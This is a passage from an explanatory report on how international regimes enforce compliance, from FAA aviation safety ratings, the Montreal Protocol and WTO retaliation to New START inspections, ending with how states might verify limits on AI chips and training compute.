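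The FATF's defenders argue that a small country with lax rules can become a route for money from everywhere else, so exempting it would defeat the purpose. The FATF tells banks to assess customers individually rather than abandon whole countries, but can't force them to. In October 2026, it agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

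The FATF also evaluates its own members and has put some of them on the grey list, including Turkey and South Africa, but no G7 country has ever been on either list. At the same October meeting, the FATF adopted a report on the United States, which is due for publication in December.

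## Making market access depend on compliance

When the FATF puts a country on its grey list, each bank decides how to respond. A government can make the consequence more certain with a market access condition, a rule that lets in another country's goods, ships, aircraft or banks only if that country's government meets a standard. In an unusually open example, the United States grades other countries' aviation regulators and restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fail.

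### Audits and ratings in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes safety standards for international flights, and each member state applies them to its own airlines. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well states do this. Its auditors check whether a state has the necessary laws, inspectors and technical guidance, and score it on the share of questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* gives an average score of 68.67 percent overall and 56.05 percent for accident investigation. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the 2025 average at 69 percent and lists the weakest areas as fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and inspecting airlines regularly. ICAO publishes each state's scores, but it can't stop a state's airlines from flying.

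The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop foreign airlines from flying to the United States, because the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets every state decide which scheduled foreign services to admit. The FAA began assessing foreign regulators in 1992 and publishing the results in 1994. It assesses those regulators against ICAO's standards, not its own.

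According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, an assessment usually takes a small team of safety inspectors and a lawyer about a week in the country. They work through a checklist with eight headings: aviation law, operating regulations, the regulator's organisation, staff training, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance of airlines and the correction of safety problems. If they find faults, the regulator can present its corrections in a final round of discussions. A country goes into Category 1 if it meets the standard under all eight headings, and into Category 2 otherwise. Because the rating covers the government's oversight, a well-run airline suffers if its regulator is weak.

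Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States can continue at the same level, under closer scrutiny, but can't expand or change their services. Airlines from that country that don't already fly there can't start. Both groups can get around these limits by hiring aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline based in the United States or a Category 1 country. To regain Category 1 status, the country's regulator has to correct the faults, with American technical help if it wants it, and pass a reassessment.

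An ICAO audit can lead to a penalty that ICAO could not impose. In December 2012, ICAO's auditors raised two "significant safety concerns" about India, and ICAO accepted India's corrections the following August. The FAA still examined the Indian regulator in September and December 2013 and downgraded it from Category 1 in January 2014, as ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) recounts. The main problem was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015. The FAA finished another audit there on 20 November 2026 but will probably not announce the outcome for several months.

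The FAA believes that its ratings have improved oversight worldwide. Its policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) reports that two-thirds of the regulators the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, while 90 percent of rated countries had since reached Category 1. By April 2025, only four of the 84 entries in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states. But the comparison overstates the improvement, because a country that failed and gave up can disappear from the figures. Since 2013, the FAA has removed countries whose airlines no longer serve the United States or sell seats through American partners and whose regulators have little contact with it. The ratings also describe regulators, so they don't show how much accident rates changed.

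### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA reassessed Mexico between October 2020 and February 2021 and moved it to Category 2 on 25 May 2021. Besides the usual freeze on new services, the downgrade stopped American airlines from selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). The FAA sent experts several times to help and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023. This downgrade lasted more than two years, while an earlier one lasted four months, according to AirInsight, so pressure from airlines doesn't guarantee quick reform.

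Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) reports that the three main Mexican airlines carried about 32 percent of traffic between the two countries before the downgrade and 27 percent in the first half of 2023. Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* puts Mexican airlines' share at 21 percent in March 2022. The downgrade may not explain the whole loss, since American airlines were also recovering from the pandemic. The 2020 collapse of another Mexican airline, Interjet, also lowers any later figure for the whole Mexican industry.

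Flight schedules are better evidence. Cranky Flier's *The Handcuffs Are Off, Mexican Airlines Can Grow Again* shows that two low-cost airlines, Volaris and Viva, more or less stopped adding flights to the United States after May 2021 but kept growing elsewhere. A shortage of passengers or aircraft would probably have slowed them everywhere. Volaris partly got around the limit by using larger planes on its American routes, with more than 200 seats per flight, up from around 175 before the pandemic.

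*The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) compares six countries that had been in Category 2, including Mexico and India, with twelve others between 1994 and 2018. It estimates that a downgrade cut a country's air passengers by 22.7 percent, though the standard error implies a range from a 42 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. The central figure seems too high for a measure that only freezes flights to one country. The European Union has often banned a country's airlines soon after an American downgrade, which could explain part of the estimated fall. An earlier study of the Philippines, cited in the paper, found that the American downgrade had little effect but the European ban reduced tourism significantly.

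Mexico's rating is under review again. The FAA carried out an assessment on 10–14 August 2026 (Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026)). It made 21 observations on 339 items, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*. Mexico stays in Category 1 for now. The FAA planned to check the corrections in December and report the result in February 2027.

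### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

The FAA acts alone, but governments can also restrict trade jointly. From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, from countries outside the treaty. In 1993, they stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and began banning imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Without these limits, CFC producers could have moved to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to treaty members.

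Developing countries also got more time and money. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production and use by 1996, while developing countries with low consumption per person had until 2010. In 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund, financed by richer countries, that pays the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The fund has spent more than $4 billion on such help since 1991.

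Every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol by 2009. By UN estimates, the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it originally covered. That figure relies on governments' own reports, and the unreported CFC-11 described earlier shows that those reports can be wrong.

The main rival explanation for this success is that substitutes were cheap. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in long-term benefits, largely from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country took part. On those figures, the United States needed no threat to comply. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell the replacements. This fits the economists' finding, mentioned earlier, that the protocol mostly formalised cuts polluters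 were ready to make.

But not all the substitutes existed in 1987, when governments signed the protocol. Aerosol makers could easily switch to other propellants, while makers of refrigerators and foam needed new chemicals and equipment. The economist Eugénie Dugoua found that patents and research on substitutes increased sharply after the agreement, which suggests the treaty helped make the substitutes cheap. Low costs in rich countries also don't explain why poorer ones joined. China and India stayed out until governments had agreed to create the fund, then joined in 1991 and 1992. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and accounts of its decision usually stress the trade limits. The limits probably brought in some reluctant countries, but they might have failed if compliance had been expensive.

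### When a country gains by joining

A simple model shows how the cost of compliance and the threat of exclusion fit together. Let *C* be the cost of complying and *L* the loss a country would suffer if all its trading partners excluded it. If treaty members account for a share *s* of its trade, staying out costs it *sL*. It joins once

*sL* > *C*, or equivalently *s* > *C* / *L*.

With *C* = 6 and *L* = 10, the country joins once members account for more than 60 percent of its trade. If *C* were greater than *L*, it would stay out even if every other country joined. The model leaves out any benefit the country gets from complying. Including such a benefit would lower the threshold.

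Suppose every small country does 40 percent of its trade with one giant market, 25 percent with a second and 35 percent with other small countries. If only the small countries joined, members would account for just 35 percent of each one's trade, and all of them would want to leave. If the two large markets joined first, members would account for 65 percent of every small country's trade from the start, so all the small countries would follow. The economist Scott Barrett makes a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol, that once enough countries have joined, the rest don't want to be left out and members seldom have to carry out the threat. The protocol's negotiators built in a version of this condition by letting the treaty take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals.

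Subsidizing or postponing the cost lowers the threshold. If a fund pays half the cost, *C* falls to 3 and the country joins at 30 percent. If the country can postpone the cost for ten years but exclusion would start immediately, a discount factor of 0.95 a year reduces *C* to 6 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 3.6 and the threshold to 36 percent. In either case, the largest market could bring in all the small countries by itself.

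### When the threat of exclusion fails

The threat of losing market access is weak against a country that trades little with the members. The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 in April 2022, but the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian airlines had no American flights to lose. Fixing Russia's safety oversight would not have reopened the airspace.

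Easy evasion also weakens the threat. If a country can keep half its threatened trade by relabelling goods or sending them through a third country, *L* in the example falls from 10 to 5. That is less than the cost of complying, so the country stays out whatever others do. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled material, which the rules still allowed. A ban on AI imports would be even harder to enforce, because a seller can send a model abroad as a file.

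Members may also decide that exclusion would hurt them too much. The European Union banned Russian coal within months of the 2022 invasion but kept buying Russian gas for years, because several members had no quick replacement. No group of countries could easily exclude the United States or China from most trade. Limited restrictions are easier to carry out. The FAA only stops a country's airlines from adding flights, so American passengers keep the services they already have. Under the Montreal Protocol, members' own producers of CFC substitutes benefited from keeping CFCs out.

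### Detained ships and retaliatory tariffs

Ports can also detain unsafe ships other than the tankers described earlier. A ship is registered in a "flag state", which is supposed to regulate it but may have little contact with it. Under port state control, inspectors can board any foreign ship in port, check its certificates and equipment, and hold it until its owner repairs any serious fault. The main shipping conventions forbid members to treat ships from non-member states more favourably, so an owner can't avoid the rules by registering a ship in a state that never accepted them.

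Ports also keep records on flag states. Under the Paris Memorandum, an agreement among European countries and Canada, authorities share their inspection results and have long put flags on a white, grey or black list according to their detentions over three years. The method takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its benchmark and allows for chance. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limits are

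0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93)).

For a flag state whose ships are inspected 400 times, the benchmark is 28 detentions. A flag with 19 or fewer goes on the white list, and one with 37 or more goes on the black list. Ships from blacklisted flags are inspected more often, and ports can ban the ones they have repeatedly detained. Good shipowners therefore have a reason to leave a badly run register, and the flag state loses their fees when they do.

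A government that wins a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser doesn't change its policy within a reasonable period. The winner must first get permission to retaliate, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount. The retaliation may not exceed the trade harm that the winner is still suffering.

| | Port inspection | WTO retaliation |
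|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A port authority | The government that won the case |
| What it restricts | The unsafe ship | Goods from the offending country, often unrelated to the dispute |
| Who pays | Mainly the ship's owner | Exporters in the offending country and buyers in the retaliating one |
| Usual delay | Hours or days | Years |
| What ends it | Repairs | A change of policy or a settlement |

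When a port detains a ship, most of the cost falls on the shipowner, who can fix the problem. Charterers and cargo owners may also lose money, and the port pays for inspectors, though it can usually recover that cost from a detained ship. Neighbouring ports need similar standards, since shipowners would otherwise send substandard ships to the most lenient one. Inspections can't reach ships that stay away, and many of the old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil in breach of sanctions avoid European ports.

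Retaliatory tariffs hurt bystanders, but they can still work when the retaliating economy is large. In 2003, the European Union threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports in response to U.S. steel tariffs, choosing products from politically important U.S. states. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December, although he said they had achieved their purpose.

A small economy that retaliates with tariffs may hurt itself more than its target. Suppose an island buys $100 million of goods a year from a large country, and its retaliatory tariff makes buyers switch to suppliers that charge 15 percent more. The island pays an extra $15 million a year. If the large country's exporters can sell the same goods elsewhere for 2 percent less, they lose only $2 million a year.

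Two small countries have won permission to retaliate by suspending intellectual property protection instead of raising tariffs. In 2000, WTO arbitrators allowed Ecuador to retaliate for up to $201.6 million a year over the European Union's banana import rules. They accepted that tariffs on some European goods would harm Ecuador's own industries, and let it suspend protection of European copyrights and other intellectual property instead. In 2007, they gave Antigua and Barbuda a similar right against the United States, worth $21 million a year, in a dispute over online gambling. Neither country used the permission. Ecuador eventually got a settlement on bananas, but the United States did not lift its gambling restrictions.

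The limit on retaliation can also make it too weak to deter violations. Suppose a policy earns a government 50 and costs each of ten trading partners 4. Even if all ten retaliate in full, the government loses at most about 40, which is less than it gained. If only one does, it loses about 4.

### Guarding against disguised protectionism

A government can use a safety or environmental standard as an excuse to shelter its own firms. World trade rules let governments restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources, but not if a government applies the measure in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries or serves as a disguised restriction on trade. Separate WTO agreements require food safety measures to have a scientific basis and encourage governments to base technical rules on international standards.

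A dispute over shrimp shows how judges apply this test. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998, the WTO's appeals body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants only about four months, and demanded essentially the same programme everywhere. The United States then accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, offered technical help and tried to negotiate a regional agreement. Malaysia challenged the ban again after these changes and lost.

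The Montreal Protocol deals with the same danger by letting members exempt a non-member that can show it meets the treaty's limits, so the restriction depends on conduct as well as membership.

Aviation raises a sharper conflict of interest, because American airlines can win business when the FAA downgrades a competitor's home country. A downgrade can also hurt them, as when Delta could not sell seats on flights by its Mexican partner Aeroméxico while Mexico was downgraded. The FAA also has less freedom to invent faults because it uses ICAO standards and a published checklist, and other governments can compare its ratings with ICAO's own audit scores.

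Restrictions can still be unfair if they take effect before the regulator has found a breach. Under a 2022 policy, the FAA would have frozen a country's services as soon as it notified the country of a reassessment. The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed marking such a country's Category 1 rating with an asterisk instead, with no automatic limit on its flights.

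A country that believes the FAA has treated it unfairly has little chance of a remedy at the WTO, whose agreement on services excludes the right to fly international routes. It must instead use consultations or arbitration under its air transport treaty with the United States, or take the dispute to ICAO's council. Even for ordinary goods, the WTO's protections have become weaker, because its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

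## How powerful states limit or leave oversight

The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States refused to approve new judges. Appointments need every member's consent, so any government could have done the same, but a small country would have struggled to withstand pressure from the others. A powerful state can also get favourable terms into the rules at the start, influence decisions informally, or leave.

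### Terms written in their favour

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Only the other members must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The United States still offered in 1967 to open its civilian plants to inspection, because West Germany, Japan and others feared that inspections would put their own industries at a disadvantage. The offer excluded anything of direct importance to national security.

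A state can also add exceptions after a treaty is finished. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a member refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds, but the 1998 US law that carries it out lets the president do so.

### Informal control of the IMF

Votes at the International Monetary Fund depend mainly on the size of a member's economy. The United States has about 17 percent of the votes, enough to block the most important changes, which require 85 percent. Loans need only a simple majority, so under the formal rules the United States cannot approve or block one alone. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that it can still take control of a loan when its interests are urgent enough. He calls this informal governance, unwritten practices that operate alongside the formal rules and give powerful states special access.

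IMF staff negotiate each loan with the borrower before the executive board, which represents the members, considers it. The board can't amend the loan and almost always approves it unanimously, so a government that wants different terms has to act before the loan reaches the board. Most can't, because their directors don't join the negotiations or see the confidential brief that sets out how far the staff may give way. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips. During the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior US Treasury officials were involved in the details of the negotiations.

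Other governments tolerate American intervention in the IMF because they want the United States to keep using it. Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that a state with good alternatives can't credibly promise to obey rules that hurt it badly. For example, when the UN Security Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States acted without its support. Weaker members still benefit from an organisation if powerful states rarely intervene in it, but frequent intervention makes it lose legitimacy, which Stone believes happened to the IMF in much of the developing world.

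To test the theory, Stone examined the conditions attached to IMF loans in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted them into 19 categories, such as budget deficits and privatisation, and used American aid to measure a country's importance to Washington. Aid recipients were 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved. Among borrowers that had capable governments and urgently needed money, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) was associated with a third fewer categories of conditions. Aid did not bring lighter conditions to borrowers under less financial pressure.

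Stone concludes that governments save their influence in Washington for emergencies, because aid recipients got easier terms only when they were short of money. This pattern is better evidence of influence than a simple link between aid and easy terms. Some unmeasured difference between aid recipients and other countries could explain a simple link, but it would be odd for that difference to matter only in emergencies.

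Earlier, Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, had found that developing countries that moved politically towards the United States between 1985 and 1994 became more likely to receive a loan. Many later studies measured closeness to the United States by how similarly a country voted in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, object that a government gives up little by casting these votes, and that the votes don't measure how much the government matters to Washington. They repeated the analysis using the treaties and the international organisations that a borrower and the United States had both joined. The table shows what happened when a country's political distance from the United States increased by one standard deviation.

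| Measure of distance | Chance of a new IMF programme in a given year | Size of programme | Conditions (weighted count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | about 3 percentage points lower | no clear change | about 10 more |
| Treaties | about 6 points higher | about 60% larger | about 10 more |
| Organisations | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Organisations that can press states to comply | no clear change | no clear change | about 26 more |

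If the United States steered loans to its friends, countries at a greater political distance from it should have received fewer and smaller programmes. They received fewer only when distance was measured by UN votes, and that result is weak. Copelovitch and Powers also found that a borrower's distance from the average of the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) usually predicted its treatment about as well as its distance from the United States alone. The five have similar friends, so apparent American favouritism may reflect an interest they share. When they disagree, the United States doesn't always get its way. In 1989, it supported a larger loan to Mexico, but British and German opposition delayed the loan.

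These results weaken the claim that the United States decides who gets a loan more than they weaken Stone's finding about conditions. He relied on aid, and UN votes had no significant effect in his models either. On three of the four measures in the table, countries further from the United States faced more conditions. Copelovitch and Powers, whose study is still a conference paper, also didn't test whether American influence appears mainly in emergencies. Countries friendly with the large shareholders probably get easier terms, but it is unclear how often the United States arranges this alone.

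In Stone's theory, the more authority members give an international body, the more the most powerful state gains by capturing it. He therefore expects weaker states to delegate broad authority only where they share that state's long-term aims. *Controlling Institutions* concludes that informal practices exist mainly to serve the powerful, so formal rules give weaker states some protection.

### Why a treaty might include a way out

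Negotiators can also give every member a legal right to suspend a duty in certain circumstances while remaining a member (an escape clause) or to leave, usually after a period of notice (a withdrawal clause). In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. Most allowed members to withdraw, but only a minority had an escape clause. She argues that negotiators choose such clauses to deal with particular problems, such as uncertainty about the future.

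WTO members may temporarily restrict imports when a surge seriously injures a domestic industry, but they are supposed to offer the affected exporting countries something in return. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, but never the ban on torture.

A limited escape clause can make a deeper agreement possible. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 3 units a year to each of two governments. With a discount factor of 0.9, a government that lost the agreement from next year on would lose 3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27 units in present value. It would gain 10 units by breaking the agreement in an ordinary year and 30 in a recession, when ministers most want to protect jobs. The threat of losing 27 therefore prevents cheating in ordinary years but not in recessions. Without an escape clause, the governments would have to choose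 a shallower agreement or let this one collapse in the first recession.

An escape clause could let a government suspend its duties for a year if it pays its partner 12. In an ordinary year the government would gain only 10 by suspending them, so it complies. In a recession it would gain 30, so it pays and the agreement survives. If the price were less than 10, governments would use the clause every year, and if it were well above 27, they would do better to cheat. With a suitable price, nobody has to prove that the emergency is real.

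Withdrawal clauses can attract cautious members. A country that might be outvoted has more reason to join if it can leave when the majority changes the rules. Organisations that decide by majority or weighted voting are more likely to have such a clause than those that require unanimity.

The notice period gives other members time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for its departure, but it may be too short. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. A state that already has highly enriched uranium metal could spend that time preparing everything else it needs for a weapon while still under inspection, then finish the weapon soon after it left.

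### How often states leave

States left international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year on average, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The paper found no increase in recent years. About 90 percent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the states that left later returned.

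Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as a last attempt to change an organisation after votes and diplomacy have failed. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less leverage later. Threatening to leave can be enough to get changes. In 2018, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, then stayed after winning lower costs.

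States were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, although the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism was an important cause. One departure seldom leads to others, but the risk is higher when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries had followed by 2017.

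The figures cover only formal organisations with a secretariat, so they leave out withdrawals from most arms control treaties and from the Paris climate agreement. They also count every departure equally, whether the member paid a fifth of the budget or almost nothing. They don't count states that stay but stop paying or block appointments.

The United States has been leaving more international bodies than usual. In January 2026, President Trump announced plans to leave 66, about half of them within the UN system. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only a handful of the 66 are among the 90 or so formal intergovernmental organisations to which the country belongs. The list also includes bodies that have no member states, such as the United Nations University. The United States kept its seats in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where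 it has the largest share of votes. It seems to be leaving mostly bodies where it has less influence, though the list includes the UN's main climate convention.

The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization also took effect in January 2026. The organisation's constitution has no provision for withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice, and the other members accepted this. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December 2026. It has left twice before and returned both times.

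### Four arrangements that lost their hold

A state can escape oversight by leaving, by disabling the body that judges it, or by letting a treaty run out.

| Arrangement | How it lost its hold | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in North Korea | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 | First nuclear test in 2006; later UN sanctions |
| WTO appeals | The United States blocked new judges; too few remained after December 2019 | Some members set up a substitute |
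| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of a breach | No limit on this class of missile |
| New START | Expired on 5 February 2026 | No binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals |

North Korea's case shows that a poor, weak state can also leave oversight if it is willing to accept the consequences. It first gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether it legally left. North Korea has kept its weapons despite sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace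 Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads.

The United States is still a member of the WTO and benefits from its rules, but it has made unfavourable rulings easier to avoid. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and no judges are left to hear appeals. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed the following month, which left the cases unresolved. Other governments have also done this, including Indonesia after it lost a case over nickel exports. Successive American administrations have complained that the appeals judges exceeded their powers, and some other members partly agree. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but that agreement cannot bind the United States without its consent.

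The end of the intermediate-range missile treaty shows how little a state can do about a breach by an equal. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so Washington relied heavily on intelligence that it was reluctant to publish. After five years of talks and pressure, the United States withdrew, which freed Russia from the ban as well. The United States also left because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned ranges. In August 2025, Russia said it no longer felt bound by its promise not to be the first to deploy such missiles.

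New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its term was ten years, with one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. The limits would then end without either government having to withdraw. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one rather than an extension. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither government has to let the other check its compliance.

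### Inspectors at missile bases

Despite these failures, the two strongest nuclear powers allowed foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive military sites for decades. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

New START let each side make up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host removed its nose cone so that they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

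Checking one missile per visit was enough to make cheating risky. If a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and its rival had used all ten of its yearly base visits to check randomly chosen missiles, the chance of finding at least one violation would have been 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, in a year and about 96 percent over three years. The two governments also told each other about movements of missiles and bombers, which made it harder to hide one between visits.

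The US State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty by February 2023. Inspections began in 2011 and stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States and Russia could together make 36 a year, so in that period they used nearly every inspection the treaty allowed.

Both countries had good reasons to accept inspections. Each gained the same access that it gave, and without inspections each might have overestimated the other's forces and built more weapons. The inspections also revealed little that would have helped an attacker, because each country already knew where the other's missile silos were and kept other weapons on hard-to-find submarines. China, whose arsenal is much smaller and depends more on concealment, has refused to join talks on similar limits.

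The same reciprocity made inspections easy to stop. In August 2022, as the two governments discussed restarting them, Russia barred inspectors from its bases, claiming that sanctions made it harder for its own teams to travel to the United States. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding data and refusing Russian inspections. It had no court to turn to and could not force Russia to readmit American inspectors.

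## Checking whether states keep limits on AI development

Inspectors could check compliance with New START because they could count the warheads on a missile. An agreement on AI would restrict software, which its owner can copy in minutes and store anywhere, so negotiators would need to find something else for inspectors to count.

An agreement might limit the chips a state owns, the computation it uses to train a model, what its models can do, or what it uses them for. Chips are the easiest for outsiders to observe, because they are physical objects that come from a few factories and mostly sit in large buildings. Computation leaves less evidence, but outsiders can estimate it if they know how many chips ran and for how long. They have to test a model to find out what it can do, which requires the owner's cooperation and some proof that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart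 write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the science of testing models is also still at an early stage. Uses are the hardest to observe, because the same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army.

Some laws for companies already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a model's abilities become clear only afterwards.

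### Why most proposals start with chips

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the same few companies. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms supply the special memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre or, if that failed, stop production. They assess only technical feasibility, and stopping production would be an enormous economic and diplomatic step. Their conclusion would also be weaker if China built its own supply chain.

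Large data centres are hard to overlook. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, AI chips introduced in 2022, draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need industrial cooling equipment. A limit on chips would resemble the equipment rule for oil tankers. Inspectors could check it fairly easily, but it wouldn't control how anyone used the chips.

### What a chip count reveals

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation) and the length of the run:

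training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would take about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposed agreements that would ban training starting at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table gives the time needed to reach each total.

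| Training compute (FLOP) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Counting a state's chips therefore gives an upper limit on how much training it can do in a given time. If a country had only 1,000 such chips, inspectors could tell from the count alone that it couldn't finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. The limit is approximate because engineers can improve utilisation. At 50 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips would need 231 days for the run instead of 290.

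Counting chips is much less informative when a state has many of them. In a year, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, which is enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations or for a year of answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for. To rule out a single run of 10²⁶, they would have to account for more than 92 percent of the year's computation. If the limit were 10²⁴, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plutonium plants, where an ordinary measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb.

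### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for this kind of accounting. States would declare their large data centres and what they had used them for. A verifier, which could be another government or an international body, would then check that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres were missing from the declaration. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. If the verifier could catch 90 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 percent in hidden ones, its real detection rate would be about 30 percent.

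Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for months. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

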